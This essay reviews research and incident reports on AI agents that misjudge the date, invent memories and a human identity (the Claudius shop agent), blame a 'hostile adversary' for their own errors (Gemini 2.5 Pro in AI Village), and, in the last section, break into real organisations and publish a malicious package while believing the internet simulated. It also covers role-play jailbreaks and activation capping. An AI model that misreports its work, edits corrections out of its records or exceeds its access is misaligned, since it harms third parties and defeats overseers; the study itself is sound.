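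van Adrichem and colleagues found a much larger difference between two of the same models on a related task. When the instructions stated a year, Qwen3.5-27B always gave that year as the current one, while Gemma3-27B did so for only 29.6% of the years tested. But those years ran from 1900 to 2250, and a model can reasonably doubt that it is 1900. Gemma may also have failed for reasons unrelated to disbelief, since the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave the stated year 98.6% of the time.

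### Missing information and distrusted information

Better information is enough to fix some date errors. In the thread about the security camera, one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's web app but gave May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user explained that models in the web app can look up the date with search and other tools.

Karpathy's exchange seems to fit this pattern because search ended the argument, but the model had already rejected accurate information from him. Search may have helped because the model gave more weight to its own tool than to a user, or because it could choose what to look up and found many results that agreed. Someone could test this by giving a model the same articles as text pasted by a user in some runs and as search results in others. If the model accepted the articles only as search results, their source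 would explain the difference.

In the February examples, the model had search results and still doubted them. More results might not have helped, because it could dismiss each one as satire or part of a test. The model learned this distrust in training, and Google DeepMind's experiment suggests that developers can change it by training on better answers about dates. Deleting the bad answers without replacing them may not work. Using another model's answers as replacements may pass on that model's bad habits.

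Training can also teach a model to use a date it receives. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained the small OLMo 2 model with a line that always gave the year as 2023. Before this training, the model gave the year stated in its instructions only 50.7% of the time. Afterward, it gave the stated year for 2023 and nearly all the other years.

Another commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present* suggests telling models during training that their knowledge will be months out of date when people use them, and that the news will then surprise them as it would someone who had spent months in a cave. This would give a model a better explanation for strange headlines than a prank or satire.

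A long-running agent could also record its doubt about the current year in its notes. If it writes that the search results were fictional, that note will still be there in the next session, even if search is turned on.

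## Early 2026: how a false memory can lead to a false identity

A doubt that an agent saves in its notes can mislead later sessions about the date. A false memory may also change what an agent says it is. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, reported a conversation with a Sarah who did not exist, and by the next morning it was telling customers about its blazer. The episode suggests a chain of six steps:

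1. A false statement enters the record, such as the conversation with Sarah.
2. Someone challenges it, so the agent must either take it back or add to it.
3. What the agent adds implies a body or a personal past, such as a visit to sign a contract.
4. A human character fits these claims better than a piece of software does.
5. The agent's later messages follow that character.
6. Notes carry the character, or a story about it, into later sessions.

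The last step has the least support, because the only note Anthropic describes from the episode is about an invented meeting with security, which explained away the human character.

Other agents developed false beliefs without taking on a human identity. The Vending-Bench agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI built one false belief on another but did not claim to have a body. OpenAI's o3 invented a laptop but did not claim to be a person. The step from defending a false memory to adopting a human character therefore needs the most explanation.

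### Defending earlier mistakes

Language models tend to stick to what they have already written, even when they can identify it as wrong in another setting. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) measured this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

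The models nearly always answered before explaining, and they were often wrong. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a new conversation, the researchers asked GPT-4 only whether 13 divides 9677, and it correctly said no. When asked about their own false claims separately in this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

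The rate varied a lot by subject. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors. The prime number results may be too high, because a model biased towards "No" would give both the wrong first answer and the right answer to the check. That bias cannot explain the results for the other two subjects, where the models had first wrongly answered "Yes".

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models do this because they are trained to continue a text consistently. Once a model has written "No", the most likely continuation is a reason for "No". Asking the models to think step by step cut their error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But in about 95% of its remaining errors, GPT-4 had again made a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

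Those models are long out of date, but later work found similar behaviour. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct in outside text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. On one set of maths problems, models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction when the error was in outside text than when it was in their own.

*MM-Snowball* (2026) comes closer to an argument over several messages. A simulated user asks a model about an object that is not in a picture, then refers to the object as "it", and then asks the model to reason about its causes or effects. Models tended to follow the false conversation rather than the picture. In these tests the falsehood came from the user, whereas Claudius itself had introduced Sarah.

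Consistency explains well why Claudius defended one false memory with another, and it implies that removing the first false statement would prevent much of what followed. But it does not explain why Claudius claimed to be a person. An agent could defend a false memory just as consistently by inventing emails or database entries, as the GPT-5 agent did when it defended a shopping script that did not exist.

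### Drift away from the trained assistant

The later stages of training teach a chat model to act as one character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from that character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose inner workings are open to researchers.

The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role under five differently worded instructions. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and averaged them for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, and subtracted:

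Assistant Axis = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations across the other roles)

The result is a direction in the model's activations that runs from replies resembling a bard or a ghost to replies resembling the trained assistant.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models ordinary professional roles and pushed their activations along it, away from the assistant end. In the role of a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen and called itself a language model, but when pushed it claimed to be "Alex Carter", a software developer with more than a decade of experience. As an economist, still pushed, it said it was born in São Paulo. Of the three models, Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life. Gemma tended to invent software-like identities, and Llama invented both kinds about equally often.

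The experiment resembles Claudius's situation because Claudius also had a professional role, as the owner of a vending machine. Models can usually play such a role while still describing themselves as AI, but in the experiment a shift in activations was enough to make them treat the role as their own life history.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, to see what causes such a shift without outside intervention. Conversations about coding and writing kept the tested models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away, especially when users confided something painful or pressed the model about its own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from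 the one before. A model's position therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was earlier.

On this account, the employees who objected that a language model cannot wear clothes may have made things worse, because they were pressing Claudius about its nature. But Claudius also described its outfit to an employee who had only asked about an order, and practical requests like that kept Lu and colleagues' models near the assistant end. The overnight argument in Claudius's context might have influenced it more than the latest message did, but 15-turn conversations are too short to test this.

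The researchers also tried to limit drift by setting a minimum value along the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer of the model, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. Suppose v has length 1, τ is 5 and h is at position 3. The smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, and subtracting −2v moves h up to position 5. If h were at position 6, the smaller value would be 0, so the formula would leave h unchanged.

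Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around a model's rules, without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. A capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in insider information, but it refused the unethical requests or steered them towards legal alternatives. A cap might likewise not have stopped Claudius from saying it wore a blazer.

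None of the three models was a frontier model or had training in extended reasoning, and the conversations were short. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer work, using 57 real sessions of people working with programming agents for up to 2,484 user turns. They copied a session at chosen points, asked the copy an unrelated question and discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the rest of the session.

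With one long session in their context, 17 of 23 models sounded noticeably less like a standard assistant. For example, a model that normally denies having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. The change was present at the earliest checkpoint and did not grow over time. Summarising the history did not reliably remove it. The size of the change is uncertain, because the five models used to score the answers across all the sessions gave scores that differed even in the average direction of the change.

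Over long sessions, the models began to sound more personal, but they didn't claim to be people, and their answers to direct questions about identity hardly changed. This is further evidence that a long run alone is not enough to cause an episode like Claudius's. However, these sessions involved debugging, which is calmer work than arguing with a supplier about whether an employee exists, as Claudius did.

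### Why the character was human

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by a writer known as nostalgebraist that the assistant is a fictional character developers never fully define. The model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data, where most characters are human.

In February 2026, three Anthropic researchers developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. The assistant keeps traits of the people it draws on. For instance, when someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors".

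Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training experiments in which models that learned to write insecure code without being asked for it also began to express a wish to harm people. They explain that training on an answer makes the assistant more like whoever would give that answer, and someone who slips security holes into a program may well be malicious. The models did not change in this way when the training prompts openly requested insecure code, because writing it no longer implied anything bad about the writer.

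A model may make the same kind of inference within a single conversation. Marks and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a reply begin with "Sure, here's instructions". The model then tends to keep complying, because the assistant now appears to be someone who complies. Similarly, if Claudius has written that it phoned an office and signed a contract in person, the most likely writer of the next message is someone who can do those things.

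This explains why the character would be human, which consistency alone does not. It also predicts more precisely which false memories are likely to lead an agent to claim to be a person. A false memory of sending an email should seldom do so, because software sends emails too, but a false memory of a handshake should do so more often, even if the agent defends both equally hard.

The theory could also fit many other outcomes. Models are trained on text about fictional robots as well as shopkeepers, so the theory could have fit just as well if Claudius had claimed to be a ship's computer. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. They also cite the blazer episode as evidence for it, so the episode is not an independent test of it.

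### The instructions and the disguised channel

The model's instructions may have already supplied most of a human character, since they mentioned an owner, a home office and supposed emails. Someone with an office and an inbox has colleagues, makes calls and visits business partners.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, October 2026) shows how strongly instructions can maintain an agent's identity. It examines a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automatic check-ins, the agent answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also said it could not message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using.

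The failure occurred because the scaffold sent Paul's instructions when a session began but left them out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history remained, so the model could still read everything it had written as Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive check-ins had gradually displaced the character, but when he replayed the incident with the instructions in place, he saw no failures in 46 attempts.

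When the instructions were left out of resumed turns, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, and in 31 of them the agent treated Paul as someone else. One check-in was enough to cause a failure, and 15 did not make failure more likely. Conversation could also keep an agent in character for a while. When the instructions were left out after a chat with a person about Paul's life and work, instead of after an automatic check-in, none of 20 agents lost the identity.

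Without their instructions, these agents called themselves Claude, the underlying assistant, and none claimed to be human. So if Claudius had lost its instructions on 31 March, it would more likely have introduced itself as an AI model than as a man in a tie. The mistake more likely came from instructions it still had.

But they had been there since the shop opened, so the set-up can explain why a shopkeeper was an easy character to adopt, but not why it happened on that day. If this explanation is right, claims to be a person should become rarer when the instructions say "software that manages a shop" and name the channel correctly. The second phase does not test this, because Anthropic changed too much at once.

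### Whether the human character came first

The false identity could also have led to the false memory. Claudius may have begun writing as a human shopkeeper before anyone noticed, and a human shopkeeper would remember colleagues like Sarah.

Experiments provide some of the best support for the idea that the character changes first and false memories follow. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen produced Alex Carter's decade of experience and the childhood in São Paulo only after the researchers pushed it away from the assistant character. Zhang and colleagues showed that one false claim leads to others, but they did not show that false claims change the character.

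A change of character can also go unnoticed. In one of Fraile Navarro's tests, the user's message did not name Paul, and all ten agents without instructions replied normally. When he asked them directly who was speaking, all ten said Claude. Nobody is reported to have asked Claudius what it was before the remark about Sarah, so its character could have changed earlier without anyone noticing.

Still, Claudius could have made that remark without a change of character. It had earlier invented a payment account without claiming to be a person, and many other agents have reported things they never did. Agents produce false memories much more often than they claim to be human, so one more false memory is weak evidence that the character had already changed.

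For what came next, it is more plausible that the false identity led to the false memory. Claudius openly played a human only after claiming to have visited Evergreen Terrace, but only a person could have made that visit. Claudius may have slipped into the role during the argument, which would make the claimed visit the first sign of the role instead of its cause.

### Sudden onset and recovery

The claim about the blazer came less than a day after the remark about Sarah, and the claims stopped within another day. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier messages fits the way the claims escalated, each one supporting the last. It would also make recovery difficult, since the earlier messages remain in the agent's context and every retraction contradicts them. The invented April Fools' prank avoided this difficulty because it required no retraction.

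A model can drift quickly in either direction along the Assistant Axis, because its position depends so much on the latest message. Lu and colleagues saw Qwen leave its role as an insider-trading broker after the user asked for a series of ordinary explanations. This fits a shopkeeper agent that settled down once it went back to taking orders, but it fits less well with claims that lasted from evening to morning through messages from different people.

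Choosing between characters can also produce a sudden change from evidence that builds up gradually. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's instructions make software 1,000 times likelier than a person as the writer of its messages. A claim to have phoned someone might be 20 times likelier to come from a person, and a claim to have visited an office 100 times likelier. If the two claims count as separate evidence, then:

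odds of a person = 1/1,000 × 20 × 100 = 2

After the phone call, software is still the better guess by 50 to 1, but after the visit, a person is the better guess by 2 to 1. The same arithmetic allows a quick recovery because, given a story about tampering, software would also be likely to make the earlier claims. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat training as purely this kind of updating, and nobody has measured such odds inside Claudius.

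The speed of the episode is therefore slight evidence for a switch between characters rather than a slow decline. But a sudden change can also come from the software around the model, as it did in Paul's case. Anyone studying Claudius's record should first check whether its scaffold dropped messages, restarted or changed an instruction on 31 March.

Paul's case also shows that a recovery can be superficial. Contradicting the agents brought back ordinary conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. But when asked who the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 apparently recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose instructions had stayed in place. Fraile Navarro revised the scheme for classifying answers after his coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar split, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. Claudius stopped claiming to be a person, but that alone does not show how it would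 have answered a direct question.

### One clear case

Claudius is the only clearly documented long-running agent to have insisted that it was a person. Marks and colleagues give two extreme examples of models describing themselves in human terms: Claudius and o3, which claimed to have a MacBook. But the o3 conversations were short chats. Paul lost its identity but called itself an AI. Marks and colleagues did not conduct a survey, so other cases may exist in company logs or on forums.

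### Replaying the episode

With one case, the most direct way to get more evidence is resampling, or restarting the recorded run many times. Investigators could start just before the remark about Sarah, after it, after the employee's correction, and after the claimed visit. At each point they would count how often the agent went on to claim to be a person. A large jump between two points would show which message mattered most. To separate the explanations, they would also have to edit the record:

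| Change | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the remark about Sarah and the argument about it | Fewer claims to be a person | The false memory came first |
| Present Claudius's false claims as another agent's messages | Claudius rejects them more often | Consistency with its own text |
| Replace the phone call and visit with invented emails | Claudius still defends them but seldom claims to be a person | Selection of a character that fits the claims |
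| Hold the activations near the assistant end | Fewer claims to be a person | Drift from the assistant |
| Change "owner" to "software" and name Slack correctly | Fewer claims to be a person | The set-up |
| Ask a copy whether it has a body, just before the remark about Sarah | It often says yes | The human character came first |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, the set-up might make a human character available, while consistency pushes the agent towards it.

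To run such a test on Claudius, Anthropic would need the equivalent of what Fraile Navarro had for his study. He used the same model version as in the incident he studied and recovered the conversation, the agent's files and the scaffold's code from a backup. Asking questions only of copies of the agent, as Ding and colleagues did, would keep a question about bodies from giving the agent being tested the idea that it has one.

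Too few restarts could also miss a rare identity claim. If a claim follows from a given point 1% of the time, 100 restarts have about a 37% chance of showing none, and it takes about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. Longer replays also need someone to play the employees and adapt their replies whenever Claudius writes something new.

Investigators could test whether notes preserve a false identity by starting one new session with Claudius's unedited notes and another with the invented security meeting removed, then asking both what happened on 31 March. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives a reason to expect a false account from the first session. When agents passed work through four stages, GPT-4o's ability to detect false statements fell by 21.1 percentage points, as checkable facts became parts of a finished account. Running the same checks between stages, instead of only at the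 end, cut the survival of false statements by 42.2 points. An agent's notes pass between sessions in a similar way, so the best time to check whether a security meeting happened is before the agent saves it to its notes.

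## 2026: agents that blamed a hostile environment for their own errors

Claudius dropped its false claims within a day by blaming them on an April Fools' prank that never happened. In another project, the explanations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for its own mistakes grew more elaborate over months, until it claimed to have proof of an intelligent enemy inside its computer.

AI Village is a project that the research initiative AI Digest has run since April 2025. Models from several companies share a group chat, and each has a computer with internet access and a memory that persists from one goal to the next. Staff usually set a new goal every Monday and seldom intervene after that.

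Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after about every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it chooses to keep. The scaffold adds this text to the agent's existing notes, which serve as its memory, and starts a new session. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them.

### From misclicks to an adversary

An agent in the village presses a button by sending a position on the screen, and gets back a screenshot. If the position is slightly off, the agent's record shows an attempt to press the right button, followed by a screenshot showing that nothing happened or that the wrong program opened. Faulty software would leave much the same record. Gemini agents misclicked often enough that their instructions include an extra reminder to look up a button's position before clicking.

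Some of the faults were real. In August 2025, agents using one version of the Firefox browser could not type in an online form, according to AI Digest's project timeline. But in September, the agents found they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. The other 52% were not necessarily genuine, because an agent that repeats its own mistake will also reproduce the result. These details come from summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain errors. Models also wrote the later timeline entries, which supply many of the dates and counts in this case.

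Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its supposed bugs names such as "Schrodinger's Repository" and "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that it once led the other agents in a week of debugging that produced a list of 26 such bugs. Both are outside observers who have watched the village for many hours, and they call their account "far from a rigorous or scientific document".

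Gemini 2.5 Pro also began to treat the bugs as parts of a larger problem. It wrote of "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers", and complained that its environment was more hostile than the other agents'. In December 2025, it and a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, were compiling an "Atlas of Friction" with entries such as "The Dock Trap" and "Search Bar Resistance".

On 9 December, Binksmith told the agents that unexpected behaviour from their computers nearly always came from a wrong input. He added that the two Gemini models were especially likely to misread their mistakes. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) quotes Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply that the "systemic failures" were "likely my own user errors".

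This did not last. By mid-February 2026, Kozobarich and Horwitz were describing a recent chess tournament in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported "game-breaking bugs" to the staff. The staff told it to work around them as best it could because it was the last day. Gemini accused them of not taking its report seriously, left the tournament and appointed itself the event's historian.

Later in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the "Hostile Environment Manifesto". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes its claim of "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". In one week in June, when the agents were supposed to be playing text-based games, Gemini recorded "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). It also tried to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, to publish the manifesto there. When the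 installation went badly, it blamed a "Total System Lockdown".

Each explanation was harder to disprove than the one before. Another agent can check a reported bug by pressing the same button. If the claim is that the whole system is hostile, one working button proves little, because the atlas has many other entries. An agent that believes in an intelligent adversary can even explain why a fault disappears when someone else looks for it.

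Gemini 2.5 Pro also began to write like a sentry, repeating "The watch is unbroken" for weeks. But none of these accounts describes it claiming to be human. The enemy it described operated through software, so its story didn't require it to have a body, as Claudius's story of visiting in person to sign a contract did.

It is hard to tell whether the agent believed its own bug reports. In their visible chain of thought, both Gemini models often treated problems as simple misclicks, while their chat messages and notes still blamed the system. They may have known the truth and reported something else. But Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model was rewriting the reasoning before anyone saw it. The visible text had suddenly become chatty, with frequent use of "easy peasy", and one passage began by noting that "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today". If they are right, the smaller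 model may have introduced the word "misclick".

At least one of the bugs seems to have begun with a nonexistent chat icon, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reported on its toolbar. When it clicked there, the calculator opened, and it named this the "chat-to-calculator bug". It also reported receiving messages through the imaginary chat window, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it could not reach them.

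### How memory carried the explanation forward

By the next session, an agent no longer has the screenshots it based a bug report on, and if it has rewritten its notes, they may keep only the name it gave the problem. An agent that starts work with "The Dock Trap" in its notes is therefore likely to count the next failed click near the dock as another example.

An agent's memory can preserve a correction in the same way. After Binksmith's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro saved an entry called "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation", which described the failures it had named as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Gemini still blamed bugs at the chess tournament. A later rewrite of its memory may have removed the entry, or Gemini may have applied the entry only to the old bugs and treated the new ones as real.

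The village's history shows false beliefs and failures occurring together, but it cannot show how much harm the notes did. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested the effect of notes more directly, with agents that build towers from blocks and keep notes in a text file. One of the weakest builders had written, falsely, that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from its file, its score for the tallest tower rose significantly, which shows that the note had been holding it back. Nobody has reported the same test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example by running one copy with the manifesto in its notes and another without it.

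### False records of the staff

In December, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs rather than take Binksmith's word about them. The volunteer could not, and the evidence pointed to the agent's own errors.

Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had itself disproved the bugs through careful testing, and it left out Binksmith's message. The note was partly accurate, because the agent had asked for the test, and its conclusion was right. Around the same time, the agent wrote a guide with the rule "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

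Still, later sessions could have used Binksmith's omitted warning that Gemini models in particular tended to mistake their own errors for bugs. Without it, a later session would find only evidence in its memory that it was good at telling bugs from errors, and might trust its next bug report more. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe the rewritten memory but do not quote it, so it is unclear whether the agent left out the warning to protect its story or lost it while summarising.

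Gemini 3 Pro also suspected that it was being tested, which the observers link to its distrust of the current date. Other agents did not have this habit, but several of them at one point convinced each other, falsely, that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

Binksmith's description of the project makes two months of silence from staff very unlikely. Staff typically send a message at the start of each goal and one to four more during the week. The agents' instructions also remind them of the current goal, which staff had set. An agent could easily have checked the belief with a search tool that sends questions to another model with access to the full chat history. The belief combined an error about elapsed time with a false memory of the agents' dealings with people.

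### How one agent's account became evidence for others

According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, the two Gemini models described their bugs with such technical confidence that the Claude agents, which usually trusted their surroundings more, gradually came to believe them. Some stopped trying tasks they could have done because the others had convinced them that the environment was broken. At times agents also decided that the staff were deceiving them, or that "user error" was a standard excuse.

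Suppose Gemini misses a button and reports a "Dock Trap" in the chat. A Claude agent saves the report in its notes. The next day Claude misses the same button and, instead of trying again, announces that it has hit the Dock Trap too. Gemini reads this as confirmation. The village now has two reports of the bug, although neither agent has tested the software and Claude would probably have called its failure a misclick if it had not read Gemini's report.

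*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a general risk. A system can store an early error as an assumption and later read it back as evidence. When agents repeat the error to each other, it can become entrenched even if each message changes an agent's view only slightly. The paper recommends recording where beliefs come from, which would have shown that both reports of the Dock Trap began with Gemini.

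*Is this machine playing?* instead suggests that agents compare notes. Its agents recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none, so a comparison might expose the errors. Events in the village suggest that this works only if the agents reach their views separately. Agents that have all read the same confident report may agree because of the report rather than because of anything they have seen.

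### The intervention of 22 June 2026

On 22 June, the staff asked every other agent in the village to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the agents remote access to its computer and told them to support only actions they believed would help. Fifteen agents arrived.

Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for help getting past a "system-level network blockade". It searched the web for a program to control its firewall, and the search worked normally. This was evidence against a blockade, but the agent concluded that it had "successfully bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary must be filtering by keyword.

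Two Claude models were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong, and two GPT models urged it not to dismantle the firewall. Gemini offered to prove its case with Firestarter, an obsolete firewall program. The program showed blocked connections, but Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that they were incoming connections of a kind that firewalls normally block. GPT-5.4 ran its own network check and found that Hyphanet's download page loaded without trouble.

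The others then had Gemini run two simple checks. It used the command "curl" to fetch something over the network, and it simulated a software installation. Both checks succeeded. Gemini wrote that the results "conclusively" disproved its blockade hypothesis and that it was "formally retracting" its "hostile adversary" framework.

The project gives two durations for this, which cover different events. AI Village counts nine minutes until Gemini declared that the watch had been "handed to the group". AI Digest's "about three hours" runs from the remark about keyword filtering to a working Hyphanet connection with published pages.

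The timestamps are harder to match. AI Digest lists the staff's message at 16:00 and the tests and retraction under 17:04. The agents may not have started until 17:00. Binksmith wrote that month that they began work at 10 a.m. Pacific time, which is 17:00 UTC in summer, and the December timeline also appears to use UTC. If so, the message was posted an hour before the agents started, and the retraction came within minutes of their start. The Hyphanet installer was running by 17:21 and the connection was live by 17:36.

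Several agents also typed into the same window at once, which garbled commands and stalled the installer, until Claude Opus 4.7 asked all but one to stop. Someone who saw only the errors might have suspected interference, and in this case other agents really were controlling the computer.

Gemini had held to its theory for weeks, so it probably did not abandon it by chance that afternoon. But staff had also told it that it was struggling, and fifteen agents were disagreeing with it, so the tests may not have been the only reason. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that the model agreed to 96% of 450 requests from other agents, so it may have given in partly because it usually goes along with them. There was no control group, such as copies of the agent that heard the arguments without running the tests. As a rough comparison, Gemini had retracted in December on Binksmith's word alone, and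 by February it was blaming bugs again.

### What a test could settle

If something was blocking the network, "curl" should fail even when Gemini typed the command correctly, whereas it should work if the problem was user error. Running one command could therefore distinguish between the two explanations, but according to AI Digest's summary, nobody had asked for that test during the previous weeks.

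The claim about an intelligent adversary made no such prediction. Gemini could have said that the adversary blocked the command if it failed, or let it through to avoid discovery if it worked, much as it had already explained the successful search. The tests could not strictly rule out such an adversary, but they removed the failures it was supposed to explain, and Gemini accepted this instead of adding another excuse.

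An agent can also blame itself too often. One that always did so would have kept retyping into the Firefox form that did not work, and staff had repaired Gemini's computer during an earlier intervention. Binksmith's claim was about the "vast majority" of cases, which leaves room for real faults. To find the cause of a particular failure, an agent would still have to repeat the action carefully, try another way to get the same result, or ask someone who has not heard its theory to try it.

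### Whether the theory returned

According to AI Village, Gemini's memory contained the full correction at the end of the day and still did a week later. Gemini had started working on the village's goals again but was no better at them. The staff wrote that "everything is now a bug", so Gemini had stopped blaming an adversary and gone back to blaming bugs, as it had earlier.

Other agents could have revived the story. On the day of the intervention, DeepSeek-V3.2 offered to write Gemini a manifesto about "The Unbroken Watch", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected. AI Village reported that Sonnet also refused to help when DeepSeek later tried to impose a made-up performance measure on Gemini, which was recovering. AI Village's post, published after OpenAI's 26 August report on the Hugging Face attack, still describes Gemini as an agent that spirals into false beliefs that its environment is bugged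 or "hostile", but does not say whether this had happened since June.

By November, AI Digest's summary of the agent's history, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, was more definite: the retraction "didn't hold for long". The summary doesn't date the relapse or give an example of Gemini again claiming an intelligent adversary. The published part of Gemini's memory from that month doesn't mention an adversary either. In it, Gemini attributes some failed work to its own overconfidence and an earlier problem to a "critical GUI failure".

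The habit of blaming the tools first is better documented. That month, Gemini twice warned that all its code repositories had vanished, but it had misread the output of a command that lists them. It also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed.

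## July to September 2026: real systems mistaken for a simulation

An agent that decides real systems are imaginary can do more damage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose belief in a hostile computer mostly wasted the model's own time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, often while treating those systems as part of a simulation.

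On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, four of which affected the same organisation.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search, so an agent could end up on the real internet without breaking out of anything.

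### Three responses to real systems

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was given an exercise involving a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. When it could not complete the exercise on the intended target, it found the real company online and broke into its systems. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. In two of them, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the company was real did not make it stop in any of the runs.

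Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. It first reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack, and called it "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine authorities behind the certificates that websites used to prove their identity, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. It published the package, and 15 outside systems ran it. When automated security scanners installed it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

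Models tend to expect an earlier year than the current one, and in this case the model treated the later date as evidence that it was in a simulation. If the certificates were newer than the model's training data, that may be why they looked unfamiliar. In a later simulated test by Anthropic, a model reasoned that the environment was dated August 2026, whereas certificates on the real internet would date from 2025.

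The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test software shut the target down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real. It suggested that the true date might not be June 2026 and that it might be in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". It concluded that it was in a replica and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company outside the exercise and stopped.

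Anthropic does not describe a rerun that changed only the date, so it is unclear how much the date contributed to either model's conclusion.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. It considered the models' belief arguably reasonable, because they had been misinformed and such exercises often include realistic details on purpose. On this view, the models made a factual error that better instructions might have prevented.

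By 31 August, Anthropic still thought the set-up had contributed, but it was also blaming the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted evidence in a way that let it keep believing in the simulation. It also cites recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

It also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An agent told that it has no internet access may conclude that a working connection is fake, but an instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not the connection is real.

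On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now described the models' reasoning as biased. It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

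### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell that the systems were real by showing each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly labelled an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It treated the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

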